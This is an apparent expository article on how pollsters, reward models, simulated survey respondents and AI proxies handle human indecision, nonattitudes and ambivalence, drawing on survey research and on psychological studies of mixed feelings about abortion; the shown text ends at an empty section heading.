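# Preserving ambivalence and indecision when machines model human preferences

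## What it means to be undecided, and which machines model preferences

Preference modelling means trying to describe what a person would choose, using a formula or a computer program. Pollsters, economists and developers of AI systems all do it, and most of their methods start from answers to "this or that?" questions. Many people have no choice to report, because they have no opinion, have mixed feelings, or think the answer depends on the circumstances. Indecision means not choosing between the options, whatever the reason. A machine that models an undecided person can preserve the indecision or replace it with a clear preference that the person never had.

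### Five reasons not to answer

A waiter asks five people at a table whether they want lemon sorbet or apple pie, and none of them answers.

Ines has never eaten sorbet and seldom eats dessert. She has a nonattitude, meaning she has formed no opinion on the matter. If the waiter presses her, she will name one of the two desserts, and tomorrow she might name the other. Drawing on decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

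Ambivalence is holding strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing at once. Tom, for example, badly wants the pie but has sworn off sugar. Psychologists can measure ambivalence by asking about the good and the bad separately. It concerns one thing, while the other states concern a pair of options. It doesn't always prevent a choice, since Tom may order the pie and still feel torn.

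Marta, Joel and Priya are each choosing between pie and sorbet. Marta likes them equally well, so she is indifferent. Joel finds neither better, but he wouldn't call them equal either. The sorbet is tart, the pie is sweet, and he can't rank them, so the two are incomparable for him. Priya would take the pie if it came warm and the sorbet otherwise, but the waiter hasn't said whether the pie is warm. She has a conditional preference, which depends on facts missing from the question.

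A good waiter would treat them differently, because Priya needs a fact, Marta will be content with whatever arrives, and there is nothing to find out about Ines. But if the waiter accepts only "sorbet" or "pie" (a forced choice), the five orders will look alike on the notepad.

### The small-improvement test

Marta and Joel are hard to tell apart because each says that neither dessert is better. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes an experiment with the same two desserts that distinguishes Marta from Joel. The experimenter adds whipped cream to the pie, which makes it taste better. Someone who found the plain pie and the sorbet equally good must now prefer the pie. Marta does, but Joel still doesn't find the pie better than the sorbet, even though he agrees that the cream improves it.

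The test relies on the idea that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. Pie with cream is better than plain pie, so if plain pie and sorbet were equally good, pie with cream would also be better than sorbet. For Joel it isn't, so plain pie and sorbet were never equal for him. Joseph Raz, another philosopher, made the same point in 1986 using careers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells his example. A person can succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither life seems better. Improving the legal career slightly still doesn't make it better than the musical one.

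For the test to work on real people, the improvement must meet two conditions. It must be large enough to notice; Chang suggests a second dollop of cream and some cinnamon if one dollop leaves doubt. It must also be an improvement in the respect being compared, so adding money to the pie would not count if the question is taste. Chang (2013) argues in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that comparisons are always made in some respect, and two careers may be incomparable for well-being even though one plainly offers more financial security.

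Philosophers disagree about what a result like Joel's shows. Some think one option really is better, or the two really are equal, and the person doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, and that Joel's desserts are a borderline case. Chang holds that such options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The dispute between vagueness and parity matters little for modelling behaviour, since on either view Joel stays undecided after the cream arrives. Ignorance matters more, because more information could resolve it. Chang replies to the ignorance view that Joel has tasted both desserts and is the authority on which tastes better to him right now. This is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, which nobody can fully sample beforehand, though Chang argues that people can be certain enough for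 practical purposes there too.

### One undecided person or two camps

All five diners are undecided within themselves. People can also disagree with each other without anyone being undecided, as when half the table firmly wants sorbet and the other half firmly wants pie. Resolving a disagreement between people requires a fair rule for trading one person's wishes against another's, while resolving a conflict within one person requires learning how that person wants to settle it. Flanigan and Si (2026) make this distinction in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* and point out that preference learning can go wrong before any question of fairness between people arises.

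The same total can result from different kinds of preferences. Suppose a restaurant makes 100 guests choose between pie and sorbet, and 50 choose pie. Every guest might waver, with a definite wish each evening that is as likely to be pie as sorbet. (One such guest, asked on 100 evenings, would also choose pie about 50 times.) There might instead be two camps of 50 who never change their minds. Or all the guests may like both desserts equally and mentally flip a coin because they have to choose. The table shows the results to expect from two further questions.

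| The 100 guests | Choose pie when forced | Change their answer when asked again | Say "neither" when allowed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All waver | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Two fixed camps | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All find the desserts equal | 50 | 50 | 100 |

These three cases come from a proof in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026). One forced answer from each anonymous person reveals only the overall balance between two options, however many people answer. Asking the same people twice also reveals lasting division. Subtracting how often one person contradicts himself from how often two different people contradict each other gives the disagreement that comes from stable differences between people. For the two camps that is 50% minus 0%, and for the other groups it is 50% minus 50%. Offering "neither" reveals the non-answers that a forced choice hides. Telling all three groups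 apart requires both repeating the question and offering "neither". The right response differs for each group. A developer could average out the wavering, serve each camp separately, and ask the third group something else.

The mathematics assumes that people answer the second time without relying on their memory of the first, but in a real survey, a guest who remembers last week's order may repeat it to be consistent. "Neither" also groups Marta and Joel with people who refuse outright to answer, so the small-improvement test is still needed.

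Undecided people also do not always split evenly when forced to choose, although the proof assumes they do. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented vote. Sixteen people must choose between X and Y, and X wins 10 to 6. When the same people are allowed to abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 are undecided. Six of those seven therefore chose X in the forced vote. Had they split evenly, Y would have won by 8.5 to 7.5. The forced result alone does not show that most of X's support came from people who would rather not have chosen.

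People's answers do waver, even over a few days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own earlier queries. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their first verdicts, and they favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons. They stuck to their choice in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people is a small group, but the pattern makes sense because a weak preference is more likely to change within days.

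### Three kinds of machine

A simulated respondent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a researcher instructs to answer a survey as a described person would, such as a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes irregularly. The researcher gives the model a question with its answer options, records its choice, and repeats this for a thousand other descriptions to get an artificial poll. When the description consists of detailed data about one real person, such as their answers to earlier surveys, the result is a digital twin. The model can indicate indecision by selecting "don't know" if the questionnaire offers it. Getting each of two answers in half the runs of the same description is weaker evidence of indecision, because the model may be reproducing a split between nurses who prefer one option and nurses who prefer the other.

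A reward model scores the outputs of other AI systems. In the usual procedure, described by Ghafouri and colleagues, paid annotators compare two responses to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. The reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. A nonattitude recorded by an annotator can therefore affect how the language model is trained. Annotators must rate even a routine greeting, about which hardly anyone has a preference, and the resulting choice looks the same in the data as a considered one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls the current procedure flawed from the start, because annotators generally have no way to report that two responses are incomparable. Some datasets offer a middle option, and people use it. In *Memory-Aware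 Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept were "about the same", a label that suits Marta much better than Joel.

A proxy is an AI system that chooses, votes or buys on someone's behalf. Unlike with the other two, its choice leads to an action, such as booking a ticket or casting a ballot. When its user is undecided, it can pick for them, ask, or wait, though waiting has its own drawbacks. There is evidence that language models tend to pick. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on preferences that left a question open. For example, if someone ranks four gifts from A, the best, down to D, that ranking doesn't settle whether A and D together are better than B and C together. On almost every comparison of bundles that the stated preferences left open, all four models used a fixed lexicographic rule, comparing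 the top-ranked items first and considering lower-ranked ones only to break a tie. This person would get A and D under that rule, which is reasonable but which the user never stated.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models, and many other models of choice, rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a score, s, and the chance that a person chooses A over B is

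P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_A - s_B)))

The chance that an option is chosen depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, about 73 percent when the option leads by 1, and about 95 percent when it leads by 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Whoever uses the formula takes on several assumptions. One number captures everything that makes an option attractive. All the people who compare are alike, with the same scores and the same amount of randomness, as *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) spells out, so that two fixed camps become a single average person who wavers. And every comparison ends in a choice, because the chances of A and B add up to 100 percent and leave nothing over. (Statisticians have since extended the formula to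 allow ties.)

Decision theorists call a related assumption completeness, meaning that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern questioned this axiom even though they built modern utility theory with it. Drago and colleagues allow a fourth answer, "incomparable", which they say can arise because the question is ambiguous or the person is confused, or because each option is better on a different thing the person cares about, such as speed and safety in driving. A common practice is to discard such comparisons, whatever the reason for them.

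The formula cannot fit Joel's case. Suppose that under pressure he takes plain pie over sorbet half the time, and pie with cream over plain pie nine times in ten. The formula must then give plain pie and sorbet the same score, and put pie with cream about 2.2 points above both. It therefore predicts that Joel will take pie with cream over sorbet nine times in ten, when in fact he is as stuck as before. No scores fit all three facts, because options with equal scores are interchangeable, and the small-improvement test shows that plain pie and sorbet are not interchangeable for him.

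Flanigan and Si trace the loss of ambivalence and indecision to models that use only the difference between the reasons for each option. Their own model represents a person with two totals, the weight of reasons for A and the weight of reasons for B. If a runaway trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, both totals are close to zero. If it must hit either the person's mother or a thousand strangers, both are high. The person is indifferent when the combined totals fall below one threshold, and in conflict when the totals are large but the gap between them is too small relative to their size. If both thresholds are zero, neither state can occur. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and its close relatives are this special case, with the further restriction that what a person wants in one situation never depends on what happens in others. Totals of 0.02 and 0.02 have the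 same difference as totals of 0.45 and 0.45, so Bradley-Terry gives each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen in both trolley cases.

### Rate and placement

Every machine that models human preferences can be tested on whether it is undecided as often as people are (rate) and whether it is undecided in the same cases (placement).

A model can do well on the rate of indecision and badly on its placement, or vice versa. Suppose a person is undecided on 20 out of 100 questions. A model that gives "don't know" on 20 questions picked at random matches the rate exactly, but on average only 4 of those will be questions the person is undecided on. Another model might give "don't know" on just 5 questions, all of them among the person's 20. Those 5 are correctly placed, but the model has made up a preference on the other 15.

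Human indecision doesn't occur at random, so it is meaningful to test whether a model places it correctly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and may declare a tie. Ties were more frequent when the two chatbots were more closely matched overall, with a correlation of -0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin. Among the closest pairs, the median tie rate was 21.1 percent. These figures describe visitors as a group, so they show which comparisons tend to leave people undecided, but not which visitors will be undecided. That may be enough for an artificial poll, but a digital twin or a proxy has to represent a particular person's indecision correctly.

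What counts as undecided also depends on the machine. For a simulated respondent, it is an answer such as "don't know". For a proxy, it is a question back to the user or a decision to wait. A reward model produces only scores, so somebody has to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Widening this margin until the share of ties matches the human share is easy, but it doesn't change how the model orders comparisons from closest to clearest. If people hesitate over different comparisons from those the model scores as close, no margin will make the model's ties match theirs.

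## Opinions on a law that did not exist: what "don't know" answers mean

To check whether a model is undecided as often as people are, researchers must first count the undecided people, usually with a survey. An accurate count is hard to get because many people will give an opinion on something they have never heard of.

### The Public Affairs Act

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. No such law existed, but 33 percent of the sample took a side, according to Tom W. Smith's research review *Nonattitudes* (1981).

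The polling company YouGov later repeated the question in Britain, where 9 percent wanted the imaginary act repealed and 9 percent wanted to keep it (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). The lecture slides *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options* list ten studies of fictitious or very obscure subjects, in which between 14 and 97 percent of people gave an opinion. The median is 28 percent, but three very high results pull the average up to 42 percent.

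Giving people an explicit way to decline removes most of these opinions. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26 to 31 percent offered an opinion. They also tested filters, phrases or preliminary questions that invite people to say they have no opinion. In the slides, the filters' effect on obscure and fictitious issues is listed as a correlation of 0.30. With two groups of equal size, an effect that large would bring 29 percent down to about 6. The correlation for ordinary issues was nearly as high, at 0.26, so filters also remove many opinions about subjects that people have at least heard of, along with made-up ones.

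Some of the people who judged the obscure bills had reasons for their opinions. The Monetary Control Act, for example, dealt with bank regulation, but many people assumed from its name that it was meant to fight inflation, and supported it because they wanted lower inflation. Smith distinguishes these people from those who confuse the law with a real one, which seems to be rare, and from those who pick an answer blindly to avoid admitting ignorance.

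YouGov's poll also showed people working from clues. Among Labour voters told nothing more about the Public Affairs Act, 12 percent were for repeal and 11 percent against. Among those told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10 percent were for it and 24 percent against. When the politicians were said to be Labour, 19 percent were for it and 4 percent against. These subgroups are small, but the answers shifted in the direction one would expect if people used party as a guide. In another British study, *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010; a different Smith) found that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to judge a non-existent policy, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. They reject the idea that such answers are a "mental coin flip".

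The slides defend such answers. Someone who knows nothing about Chad can still have a view on American aid to Chad, based on their view of foreign aid in general, and might well vote accordingly. This defense is fair for Chad but weaker for the Monetary Control Act, where people based their answers on a false belief about the bill. In both cases, someone who reasons from the same clue will probably give the same answer next month, so asking twice won't expose every nonattitude.

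### Guesses or bad questions?

Philip Converse, a political scientist, thought that people also made up answers about real policies. His evidence came from a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews, and the correlation between answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Yet the overall split hardly changed, and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less.

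Converse explained this with what he called a black-and-white model, in which some people have a fixed view and always report it, while everyone else picks at random. Under this model, anyone who switched answers between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1960 answer should be unrelated to their 1958 one. People who gave the same answer twice include both those with real opinions and guessers who repeated an answer by chance. The model predicted the correlations for the power and housing question almost perfectly and came close on the other questions. On some readings of the data, as many as 80 percent of people had no real position on an issue.

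In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen estimated how much error the questions' vagueness introduced and concluded that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. For example, someone who wants public power stations and private landlords has a stable view but no good way to report it when asked the power and housing question, so their answer may depend on which half of the question they think of first.

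Converse replied that the same team had written reliable questions on other subjects and that political elites gave coherent answers to the same simple items. Smith finds the point about elites weak because the American elites answered somewhat different questions and answered them only once.

The striking fit of Converse's model doesn't show whether people change their answers because they lack fixed views or because the question is vague. Imagine 1,000 people who answer a question with two options. In one version, 400 have fixed views and 600 toss a coin each time. In the other, all 1,000 have fixed views, but the question is so vague that each person misreports their view about 18 percent of the time.

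| Out of 1,000 people | 600 guess | All have views, vague question |
|---|---|---|
| Switch sides between interviews 1 and 2 | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, repeat their second answer in interview 3 | 150 | 150 |
| Give the same answer in interviews 1 and 2 | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, give it again in interview 3 | 550 | 550 |
| Split two and two over four interviews | 225 | 135 |

Three interviews aren't enough to distinguish people who answer at random from people who hold a view but sometimes misreport it. Someone who changes answers between the first two interviews has given each answer once, in an accidental order, so the third answer has an even chance of matching the second whether or not the person holds a view. A fourth interview would help, because people who answer at random often give each answer twice, while people who only sometimes misreport a view rarely do.

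Another test would be to ask better questions. If vague questions are to blame, clearer wording should make the answers steadier, and so should averaging the answers to several questions on the same subject. Averaging a guesser's answers only produces a result near the middle.

Researchers have mostly looked at who switches answers. If switchers are guessing, they should be people who pay little attention to politics. Achen and Robert Erikson found no link in the panel between switching and education, interest in politics or political knowledge, and Smith got essentially the same result. This counts against Converse, but general interest in politics is a rough measure, since a person bored by elections may care a lot about housing. When Schuman and Presser asked how important the particular issue was, people who called it important gave more consistent answers.

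Vague wording can't explain why a third of a sample judged a law that didn't exist, and if people had answered at random, party labels wouldn't have moved the answers so predictably. Smith doubts there is a sharp border between having an attitude and having none, and describes a continuum from no attitude through weak and changeable ones to firm ones. That seems right, and it means the number of people with "no opinion" depends on where the researcher draws the line.

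### Filters and middle options

Schuman and Presser used split-ballot tests, in which comparable groups of people get different versions of the same question. Explicitly offering "don't know" typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. A similar test in the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share who said they didn't know was 4.7 percent when the question left out that option and 22.4 percent when it included it. Across eleven studies in the slides, filters attracted an average of 16 percent of people, with a range from 9 to 24 percent.

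The wording of the filter matters too. A mild filter adds "or don't you have an opinion on this?" to the end of the question. A strong one first asks whether the person has thought much about the issue, which gives even people with an opinion an acceptable reason not to give it.

Schuman and Presser also tested middle options, such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now" instead of making them stricter or looser. More people took the middle position when the question offered it. The balance between the two sides stayed much the same, which suggests the middle drew people from both sides about equally. "Don't know" answers fell by only about 2 percentage points on average, too little to rule out chance.

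Those middle options described actual policies. Today's surveys more often use "neither agree nor disagree", which is also literally true of someone with no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* tested this with 3,113 people in Britain in 2008. Each person answered one question about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and interviewers asked those who chose "neither" what they meant. Of those who chose "neither", between three quarters and nine tenths had no opinion, and only one or two in ten had a view in the middle. The researchers deliberately picked subjects that few people follow, so the share with no opinion would be lower for taxes or crime. In a second sample, offering an explicit "don't know" option didn't reduce the number of people choosing "neither". Anyone who treats "neither" as the midpoint of a scale is therefore likely to record some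 people with no opinion as moderates.

"Don't know" has the opposite problem, because it includes people who have thought about the issue. Michigan's 1956 election survey separated "no opinion" from "not sure, it depends". On average, 61 percent of the people who took no side had no opinion, 34 percent were unsure or said it depended, and the rest were unclear. On questions about power and housing in 1958, 23 percent of those who were unsure had been to college, compared with 4 percent of those with no opinion. In other studies that Smith reviews, people who had an attitude but couldn't choose made up 45 to 80 percent of those who took no side. A model that has learned to treat "don't know" as ignorance will misrepresent these people.

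Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that split-ballot tests show that answers depend on the form of the question, but usually don't show which form is better. Researchers can check answers about hospital visits against hospital records, but there are no such records for opinions.

### People who want to save effort

Many pollsters deliberately leave out a "don't know" option, mainly because they think it encourages satisficing, which in survey research means giving an answer that is good enough to get past the question without working out what one thinks. Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this in *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in three household surveys. The people with the least education were the most attracted to the option. This is weak evidence of satisficing, since they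 may also have had fewer opinions. The stronger evidence is that offering the option reduced the number of answers without improving their quality. If it had removed mainly guesses, the remaining answers should have been better.

In a survey about preventing oil spills, researchers asked people whether they would pay a certain amount towards a prevention plan, and varied the amount from person to person. People who guess ignore the price, so if a "don't know" option had removed guessers, the remaining answers should have been more sensitive to it. According to the slides, the answers were equally sensitive with and without the option. The slides also describe people who chose "don't know" when it was offered but gave an opinion when it wasn't. Those opinions correctly predicted 76 percent of their votes in a referendum, so many of these people did lean one way.

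The slides conclude that researchers should never offer "don't know" and interviewers should accept it only from people who say it twice. This is sensible advice for predicting a referendum, because voters can't tick "don't know" on the ballot and it is useful to know about even a slight leaning. It is worse advice for someone who wants to know whether people have made up their minds. The referendum result shows that the undecided people had leanings, but people can lean one way and still be undecided.

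### Eight policies, with and without "don't know"

Much of the evidence against offering a "don't know" option comes from interviews conducted in person or by telephone around 1990. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) repeated the comparison online with 4,810 Americans in late 2022. They asked everyone whether they supported or opposed eight policies, including a minimum wage, a border security measure and the estate tax. A random half could also answer "don't know", and everyone could skip any question.

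Without a "don't know" option, people left 10 of 19,240 questions blank, or 0.05 percent. With the option, they gave no opinion on 2,868 of 19,240, or 15 percent. The share of "don't know" answers was 38.5 percent on the estate tax, 20 percent on capital gains tax and between about 6 and 13 percent on the rest. This variation is evidence against what the Leiden thesis *Public Opinion Without Opinions?* describes as the consensus, that filters produce about 20 percent non-answers whatever the topic.

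The "don't know" option mattered less for the balance between supporters and opponents. Among people who took a side, it moved the result away from an even split by 1 percentage point on average, which could be chance. The largest shift was 3 points, on Covid vaccine mandates. Someone who only wants to know which side is ahead can usually do without the option. But average support among everyone asked fell from 67.3 to 58.8 percent, and a majority disappeared on three of the eight policies. On the estate tax, most people supported repeal when they had to choose, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was offered.

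People who know little about politics also responded differently from those who know a lot, which the average doesn't show. Elkjær and Wlezien asked five factual questions and separated out the 18 percent of people who got at most one right. In this group, those who had to choose a side were split almost evenly on the estate tax. Among those who chose a side when they could have answered "don't know", only 39 percent wanted to keep the tax. Offering that option also moved this group's answers by 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, and on both issues it reversed whether the least or the best informed appeared more supportive. The best-informed people's answers barely changed. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the least informed didn't shift in the expected direction, perhaps because they were following a party or a rule of thumb rather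 than guessing at random.

Elkjær and Wlezien also estimate how many "don't know" answers reflect real nonattitudes. Their reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose that 68 percent of people with an opinion support a policy, and that 15 percent of everyone would say "don't know" if they could. If all of that 15 percent chose at random when forced to answer, support would drop by about 2.7 points. If they all had opinions like everyone else's and would say "don't know" only to save effort, support wouldn't drop at all. The actual average shift was about 1 point, which suggests that a little over a third were guessing. Their own estimate is 37 percent, with 73 percent among the least informed and 4 percent among the best informed.

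These numbers are less certain than they look because they depend on a 1-point shift that the experiment couldn't distinguish from zero, and on the assumption that people who save effort would have split like the others. They also don't account for people who are torn or who think it depends, since everyone who says "don't know" is counted as either guessing or hiding a preference. Still, the estimate suggests that Krosnick's account fits people who are well informed, while Converse's fits those who know little.

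One participant first answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax and was later asked the same question without that option. The participant wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

### Which rate should a machine match?

Elkjær and Wlezien's two groups came from the same population, but their rates of indecision were 0.05 percent and 15 percent. A model that always takes a side would nearly match the first group's rate and miss every undecided answer in the second. This matters for simulated respondents because they often leave out the "don't know" answers that people give. Testers should at least give the model the question as people saw it, with the same options and filter. Even then, a model that matched the 15 percent rate would be reproducing a mixture of ignorance, hesitation and impatience.

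Differences in "don't know" rates between issues are a more reliable target for a model than the rates themselves. According to the slides, the rates that two American polling organisations, Gallup and NORC, found across issues had a correlation of 0.67. People's attitudes were also less stable on issues with more "don't know" answers, with a correlation of -0.91 between stability and the "don't know" rate. So a model should be undecided about the estate tax more often than about the minimum wage, even if nobody can say exactly how often.

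Individual people's "don't know" answers are much harder to match. Some people consistently say "don't know" more than others over time, but according to the slides, only about 20 percent of those who say it to a question today will say it to the same question tomorrow. For someone who says it to 20 questions out of 100, today's answers would therefore predict tomorrow's "don't knows" no better than picking 20 questions at random. A digital twin that misses most of a person's "don't know" answers may be doing as well as possible, and a fair test would compare its accuracy with how well the person's own answers match from one day to another.

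## Attitudes to abortion: measuring mixed feelings

Nearly everyone has heard of abortion, and many people know someone who has had one. Someone who can't take a side on it is therefore more likely to see strong reasons both ways, and less likely to have a nonattitude, than someone who can't take a side on the Monetary Control Act. A person may want women to control their own bodies and also believe that a fetus has a right to live. Ordinary poll questions don't let people express both views, so psychologists who wanted to study ambivalence had to ask in other ways.

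### The trouble with the midpoint

Most attitude questions use one scale that runs from "strongly against" to "strongly for", with neutral in the middle. Someone with strong feelings on both sides has to pick a point near the middle, and so does someone who has never cared. *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence* (Priester and Petty, 1996) illustrates the problem with Hamlet, who both longs for death and dreads it, but would come out as neutral on a single scale.

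A single scale can also merge separate questions. For *How Americans Understand Abortion* (2020), the sociologist Tricia Bruce and four colleagues interviewed 217 Americans and asked them to place themselves on a scale from 1 ("most pro-choice") to 10 ("most pro-life"). Ian chose 8, Celeste chose 6, Madeline chose 2 to 3, and Lydia refused to place herself. Yet all four were morally opposed to abortion and thought it should be legal under any circumstances. They need not be ambivalent, since a person can consistently think that something is wrong and that the government should stay out of it. But a model trained only on their numbers would classify Ian as pro-life and Madeline as pro-choice.

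### Two questions instead of one

In 1972 the psychologist Kalman Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in half, so that people rate how positive their evaluation of something is, ignoring anything negative, and then how negative it is, ignoring anything positive. Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna (2002), in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, used this method for abortion. They asked students to consider only its favourable aspects and rate their evaluation as not at all, slightly, quite or extremely favourable, and then asked the same about its unfavourable aspects.

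Suppose three people answer such questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Nora is torn, Felix has hardly thought about abortion, and Greta firmly supports allowing it.

| | Positive (P) | Negative (N) | P - N | Kaplan's score | Griffin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Felix | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Greta | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | -0.5 |

A single scale roughly records the difference P - N, which is zero for both Nora and Felix. Kaplan's score adds the two ratings and subtracts the gap between them, so it always equals twice the lower rating. It gives Nora and Felix different scores, but it gives Felix and Greta the same score because the lower rating is 1 for both.

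Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin (1995) thought that ambivalence should be higher when the two evaluations are strong, and also when they are similar in strength. Their measure, usually called the Griffin formula, takes the average of the two ratings and subtracts the gap:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 - |P - N|

Greta's average is 2.5 and her gap is 3, so she gets -0.5, the lowest possible score on this scale. The negative sign has no special meaning.

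The Griffin formula can still give the same score to people with very different attitudes. Someone who feels extremely positive and slightly negative about legal abortion, with ratings of 4 and 2, gets a score of 1, the same as Felix, who doesn't care. Researchers should therefore keep the two ratings as well as the score.

### Having mixed feelings and feeling torn

A formula can label someone ambivalent who doesn't feel any conflict. Priester and Petty compared such formulas with the alternative of asking people directly whether they feel torn. They had 323 psychology students rate their positive and negative reactions, from 0 to 10, to legalized abortion, their mothers, hamburgers from a fast-food chain, neutral wall paint and a few other things. About half an hour before or after, the students rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt about each.

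Calculated and felt ambivalence were only loosely correlated. The correlation was 0.44 for the Griffin formula, 0.41 for Kaplan's, and between 0.36 and 0.43 for three others. Thompson and her colleagues had found 0.40 for the Griffin formula. Even the best formula accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how torn people felt.

Some of this is measurement error. The three questions about feeling torn agreed with each other only moderately (reliability 0.6 out of 1). Correcting for that would raise 0.44 to about 0.57, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

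The formulas also fail to match some of the students' answers. If one student's ratings are 10 and 5 and another's are 5 and 5, the Griffin formula gives the second student twice the score of the first, 5 against 2.5. But when the lower rating was above 1, the higher rating made no detectable difference to how torn students felt, so these two should feel about equally torn, as Kaplan's formula predicts. Kaplan's formula fails when the lower rating is zero. It then gives every student a score of zero, although students with only a slight positive reaction felt more ambivalent than students with only a strong one.

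Priester and Petty found the same pattern when 151 other students judged imaginary people described by lists of traits such as "honest" and "cruel". Because the experimenters chose how many good and bad traits each person had, the result also shows that conflicting information causes people to feel torn.

Oddly, people with one weak reaction and no opposing one report feeling ambivalent. Priester and Petty suggest that these people may suspect drawbacks they haven't heard about. They also credit a colleague, Glen Hass, with arguing that such people are uncertain rather than ambivalent. If Hass is right, asking people whether they feel torn or indecisive also measures some of the ignorance that Kaplan's method was meant to separate out.

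Newby-Clark and colleagues looked for another reason for the low correlation. They thought that people with conflicting evaluations might not feel torn unless both sides came to mind together. In a telephone survey of 198 students, calculated and felt ambivalence about abortion correlated at 0.39. The researchers also timed the answers, and found that the relationship was stronger when both evaluations came quickly (a standardised slope of 0.55) than when they came slowly or at different speeds (0.19). A laboratory study with 69 students gave a similar result.

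In a third study, they tried to bring both sides to mind. They recruited 154 women who had shown at least some ambivalence about abortion weeks earlier. Half of them rated the positive and negative sides again and copied their ratings onto two more forms, supposedly for other researchers. Among women who cared a lot about being consistent, this exercise raised the slope between their earlier ratings and how torn they felt from 0.05 to 0.77. It made no difference to women who cared little about consistency. So someone can hold two strong, opposed evaluations for weeks and feel torn only when something brings both to mind. A survey that asks about both sides may itself do that. Later research hasn't overturned the basic finding. *When objective ambivalence leads to subjective ambivalence* also describes the link between conflicting reactions and feeling conflicted as weak.

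The pair of ratings shows what a person would weigh if the subject came up, and the direct question shows whether the person is struggling with it now. Researchers modelling preferences can't reliably infer either measure from the other.

### Torn about which abortions?

Stephen Craig, James Kane and Michael Martinez adapted the method of separate ratings to study ordinary voters. In *Sometimes You Feel Like a Nut, Sometimes You Don't* (2002), they analysed two statewide telephone surveys in Florida and distinguished elective abortions, such as when a married woman wants no more children, from traumatic ones, such as after a rape. Many voters were ambivalent, but how strongly depended on the circumstances. They found almost no relationship between ambivalence about elective abortions and ambivalence about traumatic ones.

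This makes sense if different people feel torn about the two kinds of case. Someone who readily accepts abortion after rape may feel torn about elective abortion, while someone who firmly rejects elective abortion may feel torn about abortion after rape. If so, "ambivalent about abortion" is too coarse a description to give a simulated respondent, because it doesn't specify which cases the person finds hard.

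Michael Alvarez and John Brehm tried to detect ambivalence without asking people about it. In *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995), they predicted people's answers from their values and looked at how far the answers strayed from the predictions. Standard models of yes-or-no answers assume that everyone is equally predictable. Alvarez and Brehm let predictability vary from person to person and found that answers about abortion were harder to predict when people's values conflicted. They took the extra variation as a sign of ambivalence.

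This method works on old surveys that had no questions about mixed feelings, but people can be unpredictable for reasons other than ambivalence. *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?* (Alvarez and Brehm, 1997) applied the same approach to four racial policies and concluded that the variation came from uncertainty, not ambivalence. One way to distinguish the two is by the effect of information, which should make uncertain people more predictable but need not do so for ambivalent people.

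Information doesn't remove another difficulty. If each person answers a question once, the answers vary only between people who look alike to the researcher. As with the restaurant's guests, this variation can't show whether religious supporters of women's rights are each torn or have split into two groups with settled views.

### What "it depends" depends on

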